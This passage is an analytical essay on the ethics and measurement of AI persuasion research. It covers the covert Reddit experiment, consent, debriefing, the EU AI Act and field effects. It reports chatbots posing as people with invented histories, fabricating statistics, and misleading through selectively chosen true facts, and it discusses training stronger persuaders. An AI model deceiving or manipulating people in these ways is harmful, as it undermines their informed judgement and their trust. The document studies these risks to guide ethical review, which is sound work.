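Profiling people, the most intrusive part of the experiment, made no detectable difference. The other figures also need some caution, partly because the researchers analysed only 478 of the 1,061 posts they commented on, leaving out those that someone later deleted. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* counts 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or about 8%. A delta is a public courtesy as well as a sign of a changed mind. Since people post on this forum to hear opposing arguments, the experiment reveals little about selective exposure.

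### Review, disclosure and withdrawal

According to the draft, the university's ethics committee approved the study. But a university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The committee's opinions are not legally binding, and the researchers went ahead without following the last two recommendations. The moderators say the researchers also switched from the "values based arguments" the committee had authorised to personalised ones without consulting it again.

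The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators filed a complaint with the university, waited for its reply, and told the forum on 26 April. By then, the university had given the lead researcher a formal warning. It had also said that it could not forbid publication and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal.

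Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. Reddit's automatic filters had already hidden 21 of the 34 accounts from other users, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. But according to the draft, no forum user raised the concern that AI had written the comments.

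Within days, the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. They also said they had permanently stopped using the data, as Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports. The university promised to investigate and to adopt a stricter review process, which would include coordinating with online communities before experiments.

### The defence and the objections

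The researchers' best argument is that most persuasion experiments use paid participants who know someone is observing them, so the results may not carry over to ordinary life. They said that telling users about the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the importance of the subject justified breaking the forum's rules. The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on people without their consent.

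The moderators' alternative can't fully replace a field experiment, because an archive of old posts can't show whether a live person would change their mind. As a compromise, the researchers could have asked the moderators to invite volunteers for a study in which some replies over the next few months might come from AI. Volunteers would have been warier than other users, but they would have been arguing on their usual forum about opinions they really held. The moderators say they would have refused permission for the experiment as it was run, but they have helped more than a dozen research teams, so they might have accepted a different proposal.

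A second defence is that people on this forum ask for arguments against their views. They do, and this makes the persuasion itself less objectionable than it would be elsewhere, but they haven't asked for invented personal histories. A false claim to have survived sexual assault misleads a poster who sensibly gives extra weight to a survivor's comment on the subject.

The researchers also said they had checked every comment for harmful content and that none advocated harmful positions. But The Decoder found one account arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, wrote that the angry response to the moderators' post showed the experiment had done harm. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argued that the experiment had damaged the forum because members can no longer trust that they are talking to people.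 Both statements are in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

How much harm the experiment did is an empirical question, and the draft contains no measure of it. Some of the objections would stand even if the answer were "none":

- The users had no chance to decide whether to take part.
- The researchers inferred people's ethnicity and politics without permission, which is an intrusion even if the guesses were useless.
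- They knew the forum's rules and broke them.
- They changed the experiment after the review that was supposed to assess it.

Other objections depend on the experiment's consequences. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, argues that the experiment misrepresented marginalised groups and undermined public trust in science. It also warns that technology companies use such scandals as an excuse to shut researchers out. An evaluator who shows that nobody was upset has answered only objections of this kind.

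### What the rules allow

Research ethics permits some deception. The Common Rule, which governs most research on people funded by the United States government, normally requires informed consent. An ethics committee can waive or alter that requirement if, among other conditions, the study poses no more than minimal risk, could not practicably take place otherwise, and does not adversely affect people's rights and welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must also give participants the missing information afterwards. The likelihood that people would refuse should not count as making a study impracticable, because it is the best reason to ask for their consent.

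The Common Rule also exempts some brief, harmless experiments on adults from most of its requirements. If such an experiment involves deception, the exemption applies only when participants agree beforehand to be misled about its nature or purpose, or to be left unaware of it.

The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2010) has separate standards for dispensing with consent (8.05), deception (8.07) and debriefing (8.08). Under Standard 8.07, psychologists may deceive participants only if the study's expected value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. They may not deceive people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain any deception as early as they can, at the latest when data collection ends, and let participants withdraw their data.

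The British Psychological Society's *Code of Human Research Ethics* allows researchers to withhold information when they have to. Under the code, however, deception is inappropriate if participants are likely to object, or to feel uncomfortable or angry, when they learn of it.

None of these three authorities oversees Swiss universities, but the Reddit experiment would have had trouble meeting any of their standards. The British test is the simplest to apply, since the moderators' rules made the anger predictable. The test also poses a problem for research on naive realism, because the people who are surest of their objectivity may be the most annoyed to learn that someone tested it. A sensible precaution is to run the whole procedure on a few dozen people first, debrief them, and ask whether they would have agreed to take part if they had known what it involved.

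### Partial disclosure

Researchers can often withhold information from participants without telling them anything false, as Hackenburg and colleagues did when they compared AI and human persuaders. All participants gave informed consent, but the researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. They also didn't ask participants to guess, because most took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones.

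Partial disclosure suits a free-choice test. The consent form can truthfully say that participants will choose among several chatbots, discuss local issues and answer questions, and that the researchers will record what they do. It leaves out only the hypothesis that people will prefer the chatbot on their own side. If the menu also names who runs each chatbot, participants know roughly what they are choosing.

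The consent form for a perceived-bias test has to leave out more. Participants rate a chatbot that argues for one side, and researchers can't disclose this on the form without giving away the answer to the rating question. The omission matters because someone might reasonably refuse to talk to a one-sided persuader for ten minutes. Researchers can reduce the problem by telling participants that they will talk to "a chatbot that may express opinions", which is true of both chatbots and doesn't reveal how slanted they are.

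### Consent to be deceived

Some designs require a false statement. To separate the appeal of a political label from the quality of a chatbot, researchers might present the same chatbot under the shopkeepers' name to some people and the newspaper's to others. Unless both organisations have adopted it, at least one label is false. The test of whether a compliment makes a chatbot seem fairer has a similar problem, because the chatbot tells people that they are clearly objective without any evidence that they are.

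In these cases, researchers can ask participants to consent to being deceived without telling them what the deception is. The consent form might read, "We will not tell you everything about this study beforehand, and some of what you read may be untrue. We will explain it all at the end." *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of chatbots with hidden incentives, describes its procedure as authorised deception. The researchers obtained consent to the study's procedures, told participants about the hidden incentive at the end and gave them a chance to ask questions.

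A warning of this kind may make people suspicious of everything. This probably matters little for a free-choice test, as long as the suspicion falls on all the chatbots equally, but it could distort the result of a perceived-bias test. If people apply warnings mainly to sources they already distrust, the form might raise the average bias rating of the disagreeing chatbot from 60 to 66 and leave the agreeing one at 25. The perceived-bias gap would then grow from 35 points to 41 solely because of the form. Researchers can check for this by randomly varying the form's wording.

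Some evidence suggests that a general warning leaves most of a persuasion effect intact. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used chatbots to try to make people believe conspiracy theories. The consent form told participants that the information might not be accurate, but the chatbots still raised belief considerably.

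### Withdrawing data afterwards

Letting people withdraw their data gives them some control once they know the truth. Withdrawal can't undo the conversation, so it is better as an addition to consent than as a replacement for it.

Perhaps few participants will use their right to withdraw after debriefing. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people compared pairs of texts and explained their preferences. On some trials, the researchers presented the rejected text as the one the participant had picked. After a full debriefing, no one asked to withdraw. This is mildly reassuring, but with 50 people, the true rate of withdrawal could be as high as 6%. People may also be more likely to withdraw after learning they were wrong about their own fairness, because that is more embarrassing than being wrong about which of two texts they preferred.

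Withdrawals can skew the results, because the people who withdraw may be the ones who showed the bias most clearly. Suppose the disagreeing chatbot's average bias rating is 60, and a tenth of the people who rated it withdraw, with an average rating of 95. The average among the rest is (60 − 9.5) / 0.9, or about 56, so the gap between the two chatbots shrinks from 35 points to 31. In a free-choice test, the people who withdraw may be those embarrassed to have picked their own side. Researchers must respect these decisions, but they can report how many people withdrew from each group and calculate how far the result could have moved. They can also offer the choice both before and after the debriefing, to see how many people leave because of what they learned.

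### When people can't be debriefed

Every option short of full disclosure relies on telling participants the truth later, so researchers have to be able to reach them. This is especially difficult in a free-choice test, where leaving early is one of the outcomes. In the comparison of AI and human persuaders, about 4% of participants closed the page. At that rate, 224 of the 5,600 participants in a test of the exploitation contrast would receive an attempt at persuasion and no explanation. Researchers should arrange in advance to send the debriefing through the company that recruited the participants.

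People outside the study are harder to reach with a debriefing. Anyone who opened the thread on r/ChangeMyView could see the comments, and a statement to the forum more than five weeks after the last comment would miss many of those readers. Costello and colleagues avoided this problem. To find out whether misled participants would spread conspiracy theories, they asked them to write mock social media posts and say how likely they would be to share them, but published none of the posts.

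Prompt debriefing also conflicts with measuring how long an effect lasts. If researchers debrief participants at once, they can't find out what the persuasion alone would have done a month later, but if they wait, participants spend that month with whatever the chatbot led them to believe. The American Psychological Association's 1982 principle, quoted in Athabasca University's *Principle H*, allowed delays for good scientific reasons but gave the investigator a special responsibility to prevent damaging consequences. A delay seems defensible if the chatbot made accurate points about road charges, but would be hard to defend if it invented evidence about vaccines.

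### Beliefs that survive debriefing

Even a prompt debriefing may not work. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard published the classic demonstration in 1975. They asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, then told some that they had done very well and others that they had done badly, using scores the researchers had decided in advance.

The researchers then explained the deception. People who had received high scores still thought they were better at the task than people who had received low ones. In a second experiment, observers who saw both the false feedback and the debriefing made the same mistake about the person they had watched.

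One explanation is that people had already thought of reasons for their scores. Someone who heard that she had done well might have recalled how quickly she notices when a friend is upset. The debriefing discredited the score but not the memory, which still seemed to show that she was perceptive. When the researchers also described how impressions outlast the evidence for them, the debriefing generally removed people's false beliefs about themselves.

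This experiment is closer to a test of naive realism than it may appear. A chatbot that tells Nadia she is unusually objective gives her false feedback about herself. The compliment may remind her of times when she was fair to people she disagreed with, and she will still remember those times after learning that it was assigned at random. The debriefing should therefore say that the remark was random and explain that such remarks tend to leave an impression even after people know they were meaningless.

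### Correcting belief in conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result in experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, meaning they rated its likelihood of being true between 25 and 75 out of 100. A chatbot argued either for the theory or against it. Afterwards, participants who had heard the case for the theory read that the AI might have used false information and confirmed that they understood. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then went through the conversation and rebutted each false claim.

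The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. These are the average changes from people's initial belief:

| Experiment | After the case for the theory | After the correction | After the case against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −5.8 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −3.2 | −12.9 |

The correction more than reversed the effect, so people finished the study believing the theory less than when they began. Corrections also reversed the effect in an experiment with four newer models.

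The first conversation may still have had a lasting effect. In the second experiment, people who heard only the case against the theory ended up 12.9 points below where they started, while people who heard the case for it and then the correction ended up 3.2 points below. The difference of nearly 10 points could be a lingering effect of the false case, or it could arise because the correction addressed particular claims while the case against the theory was against all of it. A cleaner test would give the same correction to people who had never heard the false case and compare the two groups afterwards.

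The researchers also measured belief immediately after the correction, when participants had just confirmed that the AI had probably misled them. Few people would then want to say that they still believed the claim. One participant, whom the researchers present as an illustration, rated the claim that the government uses chemical trails to control behaviour at 49 at first, 99 after the case for it and 10 after the correction. These ratings look more like deference to the last speaker than a settled opinion. Measuring belief again a few weeks later would show whether the correction lasted.

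The correction may also have missed some side effects. In the first experiment, the chatbot that argued for the theories also increased belief in other conspiracy theories and raised trust in AI by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers measured these before and after the conversation, but the third measurement covered only the theory under discussion. An evaluator should remeasure everything the persuasion changed.

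Participants could not reliably have protected themselves. In the first two experiments, they rated the chatbot that promoted a theory as no more biased than the one that argued against it, and they rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger. Across all four experiments, however, the honest side received somewhat better ratings overall in the conversations where the chatbot followed its instructions.

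### Misleading people with true statements

In the third experiment, the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate arguments. The share of false claims it made in favour of the theories fell from 22.8% in the second experiment to 5.9%, and the increase in belief fell from 11.9 points to about 4.6. The increase was smaller partly because the chatbot refused to promote the theory in about 15% of conversations, and often ended up arguing against it. But even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by about 5 points. The chatbot had apparently misled people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

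This matters for tests of selective exposure and naive realism because the chatbots in those tests may say nothing false. If a chatbot accurately describes only the five studies in which shops lost trade, there are no false claims to correct, so the debriefing has to include the other five. Researchers should not use the debriefing to argue that the charge is a good idea, since they would then be trying to persuade participants a second time on a question with no agreed answer.

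Researchers should test the debriefing by comparing debriefed participants with people who read the ten studies without first using the one-sided chatbot. They shouldn't expect participants to return to their original ratings, since someone who has now read all ten studies may have good reason to hold a different view. If changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers need about 3,070 people in each group to estimate the remaining difference to within 1 point either way. Few projects could afford this, so most will have to report how large a remaining effect they could have missed.

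Newer models differ greatly in how much they change the beliefs that a debriefing has to correct. When asked to argue for a theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in it by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. A debriefing planned for one model may therefore be too weak for another.

### Why people may reject the news

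Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure, so their participants had little to defend. Someone with a firm opinion may react differently to learning that a chatbot influenced her, perhaps because of naive realism. If Nadia believes she sees the driver charge as it is, she will think the facts changed her mind. When she looks inward for signs that flattery worked on her, she will find only her reasons, as Pronin and Kugler's account of the blind spot predicts. That leaves her to conclude that the researchers are mistaken or that they support the charge.

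If this is right, a debriefing should work worst when the chatbot pushed people further in the direction they already leaned, because the correction then seems to come from the other side. Researchers could test this by assigning people to an agreeing or a disagreeing chatbot and comparing how much of each chatbot's effect the debriefing removes. They can't learn this from the experiments on conspiracy theories, because those excluded anyone who had already taken a side.

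Nadia may also be partly right. In the earlier example of the exploitation contrast, people with a strong bias moved 9 points after the message with the flattering remark and 5 points after the neutral one. On average, the remark accounted for 4 of the 9 points, but the researchers can't say whether it accounted for any of Nadia's shift. If they tell her she was manipulated, they claim more than they know. It would be more accurate, and probably easier for her to accept, to tell her how the remark affected the group and that people usually can't feel such an effect.

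Researchers can also measure the denial by describing the remark and then asking everyone in the strong-bias group how many points it moved them and how many it moved the average person in the group. If people judged themselves accurately, their answers about themselves would average 4, because together they are the group. If the answers average 1 for themselves and 4 for the average person, people have accepted the finding about the group but don't think it fully applies to them. A debriefing that leaves them believing this has informed them about the study without giving them any reason to be more careful with the next chatbot.

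## Limits on what may be built, whom it may target and what may be published

Suppose Nadia reads an honest consent form, agrees to everything in it and receives a thorough debriefing. Her consent still covers only her own part in the study, not what other people later do with the chatbot that flattered her or with a published list of the compliments that worked best.

Nadia's consent may not resolve every ethical problem with the study either. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm caused by the outcome of persuasion, such as a bad decision, from harm in the process. They note that on many accounts, manipulation is wrong in itself because it fails to respect a person's autonomy, though other considerations can outweigh that wrong. A review committee that accepts this view will want researchers to justify each manipulative message, even one that leads people to a sensible conclusion.

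### Building a stronger persuader

An ordinary chatbot may rarely flatter users by telling them they are objective, so researchers who want to learn what such flattery could do have to instruct or train a model to produce more of it. An instruction takes only a few sentences, which anyone could write. Training, however, changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its replies) and produces a file that other people can copy, steal or run for years. A scoring model that picks the most persuasive of several drafts, like the one in the *Science* experiment, also remains after the test ends.

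*Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of research released up to October 2025, describes work that trained models to maximise engagement within polarised communities, using data from the Brexit referendum. Even small, specialised models could generate highly viral content that suited a network's dominant sentiment. An evaluator who trained such a model to study selective exposure would have built a tool that a campaign could use immediately.

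Measuring the worst case matters because people who misuse a model won't stop at its default behaviour. Suppose a model's exploitation contrast is 0.5 points by default, 1.5 points with an instruction to flatter and 4 points after a week of training. If the developer plans to publish the weights, a test of default behaviour would miss most of the risk, because anyone could do that week of training and the developer couldn't take the model back.

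The case for studying only existing behaviour is that the 4-point model won't exist unless someone trains it, and testing it would require thousands of participants to talk to it. That effort may also reveal little. When Gemini 3 Pro was instructed to manipulate people, its use of manipulative cues on policy topics more than tripled, but there was no significant change in outcomes. A weak result wouldn't prove that the model is safe either, because someone else might train it better.

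Training a model to exploit these tendencies seems justified only when an irreversible decision, such as publishing the weights, depends on the answer and a simpler test hasn't settled it. If the developer would refuse to release a model with a contrast above 1 point, the instructed version has already failed and nobody needs to train a stronger one. When researchers train one, they can use an invented local issue, keep the weights on restricted computers and delete them on a fixed date. These precautions help, but a model that learns to persuade people about road charges may also become better at persuading them about vaccines, and the researchers will still know how they trained it after the weights are deleted.

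### People who need more protection

Children are less able to judge the intentions behind an AI's behaviour and more likely to become attached to it, according to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. The Commission adds that a risk acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children. Researchers can still learn something about teenagers without trying to persuade them. To study selective exposure, they could describe several chatbots, with permission from the teenagers and their parents, record which one each teenager would choose and end the study there. To study naive realism, they could ask teenagers to rate a transcript of somebody else's conversation. Neither design shows how much a chatbot would change a child's opinions, and researchers may have to leave that question unanswered.

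The kind of remark needed to test naive realism could harm people with delusions. A man who believes his neighbours are spying on him might be told that he sees what others refuse to see. The debriefing could then make things worse, because he would learn that a group of strangers really had planned to deceive him.

Screening reduces this danger without removing it. If 1% of 5,600 participants are in a mental health crisis and a questionnaire identifies 80% of them, about 11 would still enter the study. The chatbot therefore needs instructions to stop persuading and offer help if someone mentions self-harm or persecution, and a trained person should monitor the conversations as they happen. El-Sayed and colleagues argue for precaution partly because nobody reviews most conversations with AI. Such review is feasible in a study with a few thousand participants, but not in a commercial service.

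Researchers should also ask people about sensitive traits instead of having a model guess them. European data protection law gives special protection to information about health and political opinions, and a participant who answers a question at least knows what information the researchers have. The chatbot doesn't need the answers, so researchers can withhold the bias scores from it and use them later to calculate the exploitation contrast. A study in which the chatbot adapted to each person's score would test targeting instead, and would create a working tool for it.

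### Tests during an election

Noels and colleagues describe an experiment on the 2024 American presidential election in which nearly 20% of Trump supporters reduced their support for him after talking to language models. A large study that shifted support in one direction could in principle affect the result of a close election. Researchers can limit this risk by assigning equal numbers of people to each side.

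Suppose a city is about to hold a referendum on the driver charge. Researchers assign 2,000 voters to a chatbot that supports it and 2,000 to one that opposes it, and each chatbot changes 5% of its users' votes. The charge gains 100 votes and loses 100, so the total stays the same. But 200 people have voted differently because of an experiment. If one of them owns a shop that the charge will affect, a stranger's opposite error doesn't make up for the shop owner's.

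Balance also requires the two chatbots to be equally persuasive. If the supportive chatbot changes 6% of votes and the opposing one 4%, the charge gains 120 votes and loses 80. Researchers should estimate this difference in a pilot and compare the largest plausible imbalance with the expected margin. They should also balance the numbers within each electoral district, since numbers that balance nationally could still shift a local result.

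Tests of selective exposure let participants choose their chatbot, so researchers can't keep the two groups equal. If 2,500 people choose one and 1,500 the other, a 5% effect produces a net change of 50 votes. Tests of naive realism can cause harm that equal groups don't cancel out. If each chatbot tells its users that the other side has fallen for propaganda, supporters and opponents may both end up with more contempt for each other. The simplest remedy is to run the study after the vote, or in a city that isn't holding one.

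### What to publish

The same result can help some people defend against a tactic and help others use it. Which group benefits more usually depends on how much work publication would save each.

| Result | Use to defenders | Use to persuaders | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a type of remark | Shows how serious the problem is | Small | Publish |
| Coding definitions, and how often each model uses a tactic | Lets others detect the tactic and compare models | Small | Publish |
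| Warnings and debriefings that work | Protects users | Some, in designing around them | Publish |
| Exact remarks ranked by their effect on different people | Lets developers train models to avoid them | Large | To researchers who apply |
| Weights of a persuasion-trained model | Helps test detection tools | Very large | Withhold |

Noels and colleagues describe "threat actor" agents that researchers instructed to invent plausible statistics. These agents persuaded people significantly more than standard human arguments did. The finding gives readers a reason to check a chatbot's figures, and propagandists already know they can invent statistics. They would learn more from a ranking of 40 flattering remarks. At 5,600 participants per remark, measuring all 40 exploitation contrasts separately would take 224,000 people, which few campaigns could afford. Publishing the full ranking would give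 them the results for free.

If the wording is withheld, other researchers can't reproduce the result to check it. An independent team could repeat the analysis before publication, and an archive could give the exact remarks to researchers who explain why they need them. The original team could also send the most effective remarks to AI developers a few months before publication. Security researchers report software flaws in a similar way, but here a developer can change only its own model and can't correct the public's naive realism.

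Staged release suits models better than findings, which are harder to release a little at a time. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages during 2019, starting with the smallest version, partly because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news. Persuasion researchers who restrict what they publish have usually left something out. Costello and colleagues published none of the social media posts that their misled participants wrote. The r/ChangeMyView researchers decided not to publish, yet their draft, their instructions to the models and an archive of the comments are public. Researchers therefore need to decide what to restrict before they share a draft.

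### The European ban on harmful manipulation

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these limits into law. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain manipulative uses of AI, but only if four conditions hold together:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People then make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
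4. That decision causes significant harm to them, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban also requires material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely significant harm. It doesn't separately require that the system impair informed decision-making because, the European Commission explains, these vulnerabilities already reduce people's capacity to make such decisions.

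Selective exposure and naive realism don't fit Article 5(1)(b) by themselves, since they aren't due to any of the three characteristics it lists. They fit Article 5(1)(a) better, because the Commission describes manipulative techniques as typically designed to exploit cognitive biases, among other weaknesses. Nobody has to intend the manipulation, since a system may learn it from its training data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* attributes the coverage of unintended effects to a change in the original proposal. True statements may not be a complete defence. The Commission cites a consumer-law judgment that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions, which could matter for a chatbot that mentions only the five studies in which shops lost trade.

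Most experiments on opinion nevertheless fall outside the ban because of its harm condition. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and judges its significance by factors such as severity, scale, duration and the vulnerability of the people affected. Flattery that makes Nadia surer that the driver charge is a mistake is unlikely to cause significant harm, but it probably would if it persuaded a diabetic that he understands his illness better than his doctors and he stopped taking insulin. The Commission also places security training with fake phishing messages outside the ban. Such training may exploit cognitive biases without people's knowledge, but it is temporary and beneficial and causes no significant harm.

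The ban is therefore a poor substitute for ethical review, since a study can wrong its participants without coming near the legal threshold.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that the EU kept the wording of these two bans when it amended the Act in July 2026. The amendment added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The Commission's February 2025 guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

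### The research exemptions

Article 2 contains two exemptions for research, and the 2026 text keeps both:

- Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models that someone has specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. It does not exempt testing in real-world conditions.

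Under Article 2(6), the Commission expressly permits research into how people respond to subliminal or deceptive AI stimuli. A chatbot built only for a test of naive realism probably qualifies for the research exemption. AI systems not developed specifically for science, such as commercial chatbots, remain subject to the Act even when scientists use them, according to the explanatory text reproduced by the AI Act Explorer. In many persuasion experiments, researchers write their own instructions for a commercial model, and it is unclear whether the result counts as "specifically developed" for science.

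It is also unclear what counts as real-world testing. The Act defines it as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A covert test on a public forum takes place outside a laboratory, but its aim may not be to check compliance. A paid survey that participants complete at home is harder to classify. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* says the line between laboratory development and real-world testing is often blurred, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that in-house development is both outside the Act and part of what the guidelines call putting a system into service. Stakeholders have asked for clearer guidance, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

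The sentence about real-world testing appears only in Article 2(8). A team with a purely scientific system might therefore argue that Article 2(6) covers a field test, but it would be unwise to rely on that reading before a court has considered it.

The Act applies to any test outside the exemptions, but that doesn't automatically make the test illegal, because the ban on manipulation still requires significant harm. Under the Act's special regime for real-world testing, people must give informed consent after learning everything about the test that is relevant to their decision to take part, which leaves little room for concealment. These rules can also apply to researchers outside the Union, because the Act covers providers and deployers elsewhere when people use the system's output in the Union.

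### Three proposals

A university team wants to send 20,000 invented messages about the driver charge to five commercial chatbots. The invented users state different opinions. Some are 14 years old, and some believe that the council is spying on them. Coders will record which studies each chatbot mentions and how often it blames disagreement on the other side's bias.

The committee should approve this study. Nobody has to undergo an attempt at persuasion, so the study is a safe way to learn how chatbots treat children and people with delusions. The chatbots remain subject to the Act, but replies read only by coders are unlikely to distort anyone's decisions. The team should warn the coders about disturbing material and tell the developer about any reply that encourages a delusion before publishing it.

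Another team wants 3,000 consenting adults to choose among the shopkeepers' chatbot, its rival and the recipe chatbot three weeks before the referendum. Both political chatbots would praise users for being objective, with wording based on a guess about their politics from their social media accounts. Participants would agree to be deceived and would receive an explanation a week later. The team would then train a model on the most persuasive conversations.

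This study could answer a worthwhile question, but the committee should require changes. The team should wait until after the referendum, because a participant could vote by post before the debriefing and be unable to take the vote back. It should ask participants about their politics but keep the answers from the chatbots. It should also screen for people in crisis, monitor the conversations and debrief everyone at the end of the session, including those who leave early. The committee should refuse the training, because finding out which chatbot people choose doesn't require a stronger persuader. With these changes, significant harm seems unlikely, so the ban on manipulation should not prevent the study even if the research exemptions don't apply.

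A company wants to have a model trained to persuade post from 50 accounts on a neighbourhood forum for six weeks. The model would pose as residents, infer members' politics and health from their old posts, and tell them that people who disagree with them have been duped. The company would announce the experiment afterwards.

The committee should refuse. Members would have no chance to decline, and the company couldn't keep out children or people in crisis, or find everyone who had read the comments. It also couldn't use the Act's regime for real-world testing without informed consent. If the Act applies, concealing the AI would also conflict with the separate duty to design such systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The ban on manipulation might not apply, because a changed opinion about a road charge is rarely a significant harm, but the other objections would remain. Announcing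 the test on the forum beforehand wouldn't be enough, since people who missed the announcement would still be in the experiment. The company would have to recruit adult volunteers, move the test to a separate forum that only they can read, and drop the profiling and the trained model.

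## From a laboratory effect to a claim about risk

Suppose a study finds that a chatbot raises support for the driver charge by 9 points, and a newspaper concludes that chatbots could decide the referendum. The newspaper has assumed that enough residents would talk to the chatbot, that the effect would last until polling day, that the other side's arguments wouldn't undo it, and that people would vote according to their new opinion.

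A rough calculation shows how much these assumptions matter. If 5% of residents talk to the chatbot, 40% of the effect remains on polling day, and opposing arguments undo a quarter of what is left, the average effect across the city is 9 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.75, or about 0.14 points. The three percentages are guesses, but a claim about the referendum needs some estimate of each.

### Uptake, repetition and competing messages

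Uptake is often the smallest of these numbers. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how candidates in the 2026 American midterm elections used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters. Vector Political, a Democratic consulting firm, said it had sent over 3 million texts, which led to more than 35,000 conversations. That is about 1.2 conversations per 100 texts, similar to the 1% of people who responded to Chen and colleagues' paid invitation on Meta. The share of voters who had a conversation may be higher, because a campaign can text the same person several times. The most persuasive conversations in the UK AI Security Institute's research were long and full of information, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it is uncertain how many people would have them voluntarily.

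Repeated use could make the effect larger outside the laboratory. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed the model to build rapport with participants, but each conversation lasted at most five minutes. An assistant that someone uses every day has far more time to build rapport.

Suppose each conversation about the driver charge adds *a* points of support, and a share *r* of the accumulated effect remains by the next one. After many conversations, the total approaches *a* / (1 − *r*). If a weekly conversation adds 0.5 points and 80% of the effect remains each week, the total approaches 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 points, five times the effect of one conversation. If the subject comes up every eight weeks, only 17% remains between conversations, and the total never exceeds about 0.6 points. The formula probably overstates the effect of repetition, since people have less to learn from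 an argument the second time they hear it.

Competing messages can push the two sides apart and still leave average support unchanged, so a poll that reports only the average would not show the division. Selective exposure makes this more likely because it leads people to the chatbot on their own side.

### From opinions to actions

An opinion about a policy matters politically when people act on it. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the United States, changed how they said they would vote. David Rand, a senior researcher on the project, cautioned in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes".

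Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured a real action, signing a petition. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign one of eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A control group discussed something non-political with an AI. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

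Effects on opinions were only weakly correlated with effects on signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Telling the model to focus on information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it produced the smallest rise in signatures of the eight strategies (16.2 points). Letting the model combine all the strategies produced the largest rise, 23.7 points.

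These correlations are imprecise because they rest on 15 combinations. A 95% interval around 0.05 runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship is possible. Even so, an evaluator can't assume that the model with the largest effect on opinion will also have the largest effect on behaviour.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also found that opinions moved mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signatures rose mostly among people who did. A chatbot that attracts people who already agree with it, through selective exposure, may therefore have little effect on their opinions but still get them to act. Someone who measured only opinion would conclude that such a chatbot had almost no influence.

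All these results came from people who were paid to talk to a chatbot about a petition. The researchers acknowledge that it may be hard to get the same attention outside a survey, and that signing a petition takes little effort.

### Eight weeks with an opposing chatbot

An eight-week field experiment from November 2026, with 3,160 participants, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. When one policy issue came up in conversation, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view. Opinions shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single overt conversation. On a question with two possible answers, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The researchers infer that survey experiments overstate the risk.

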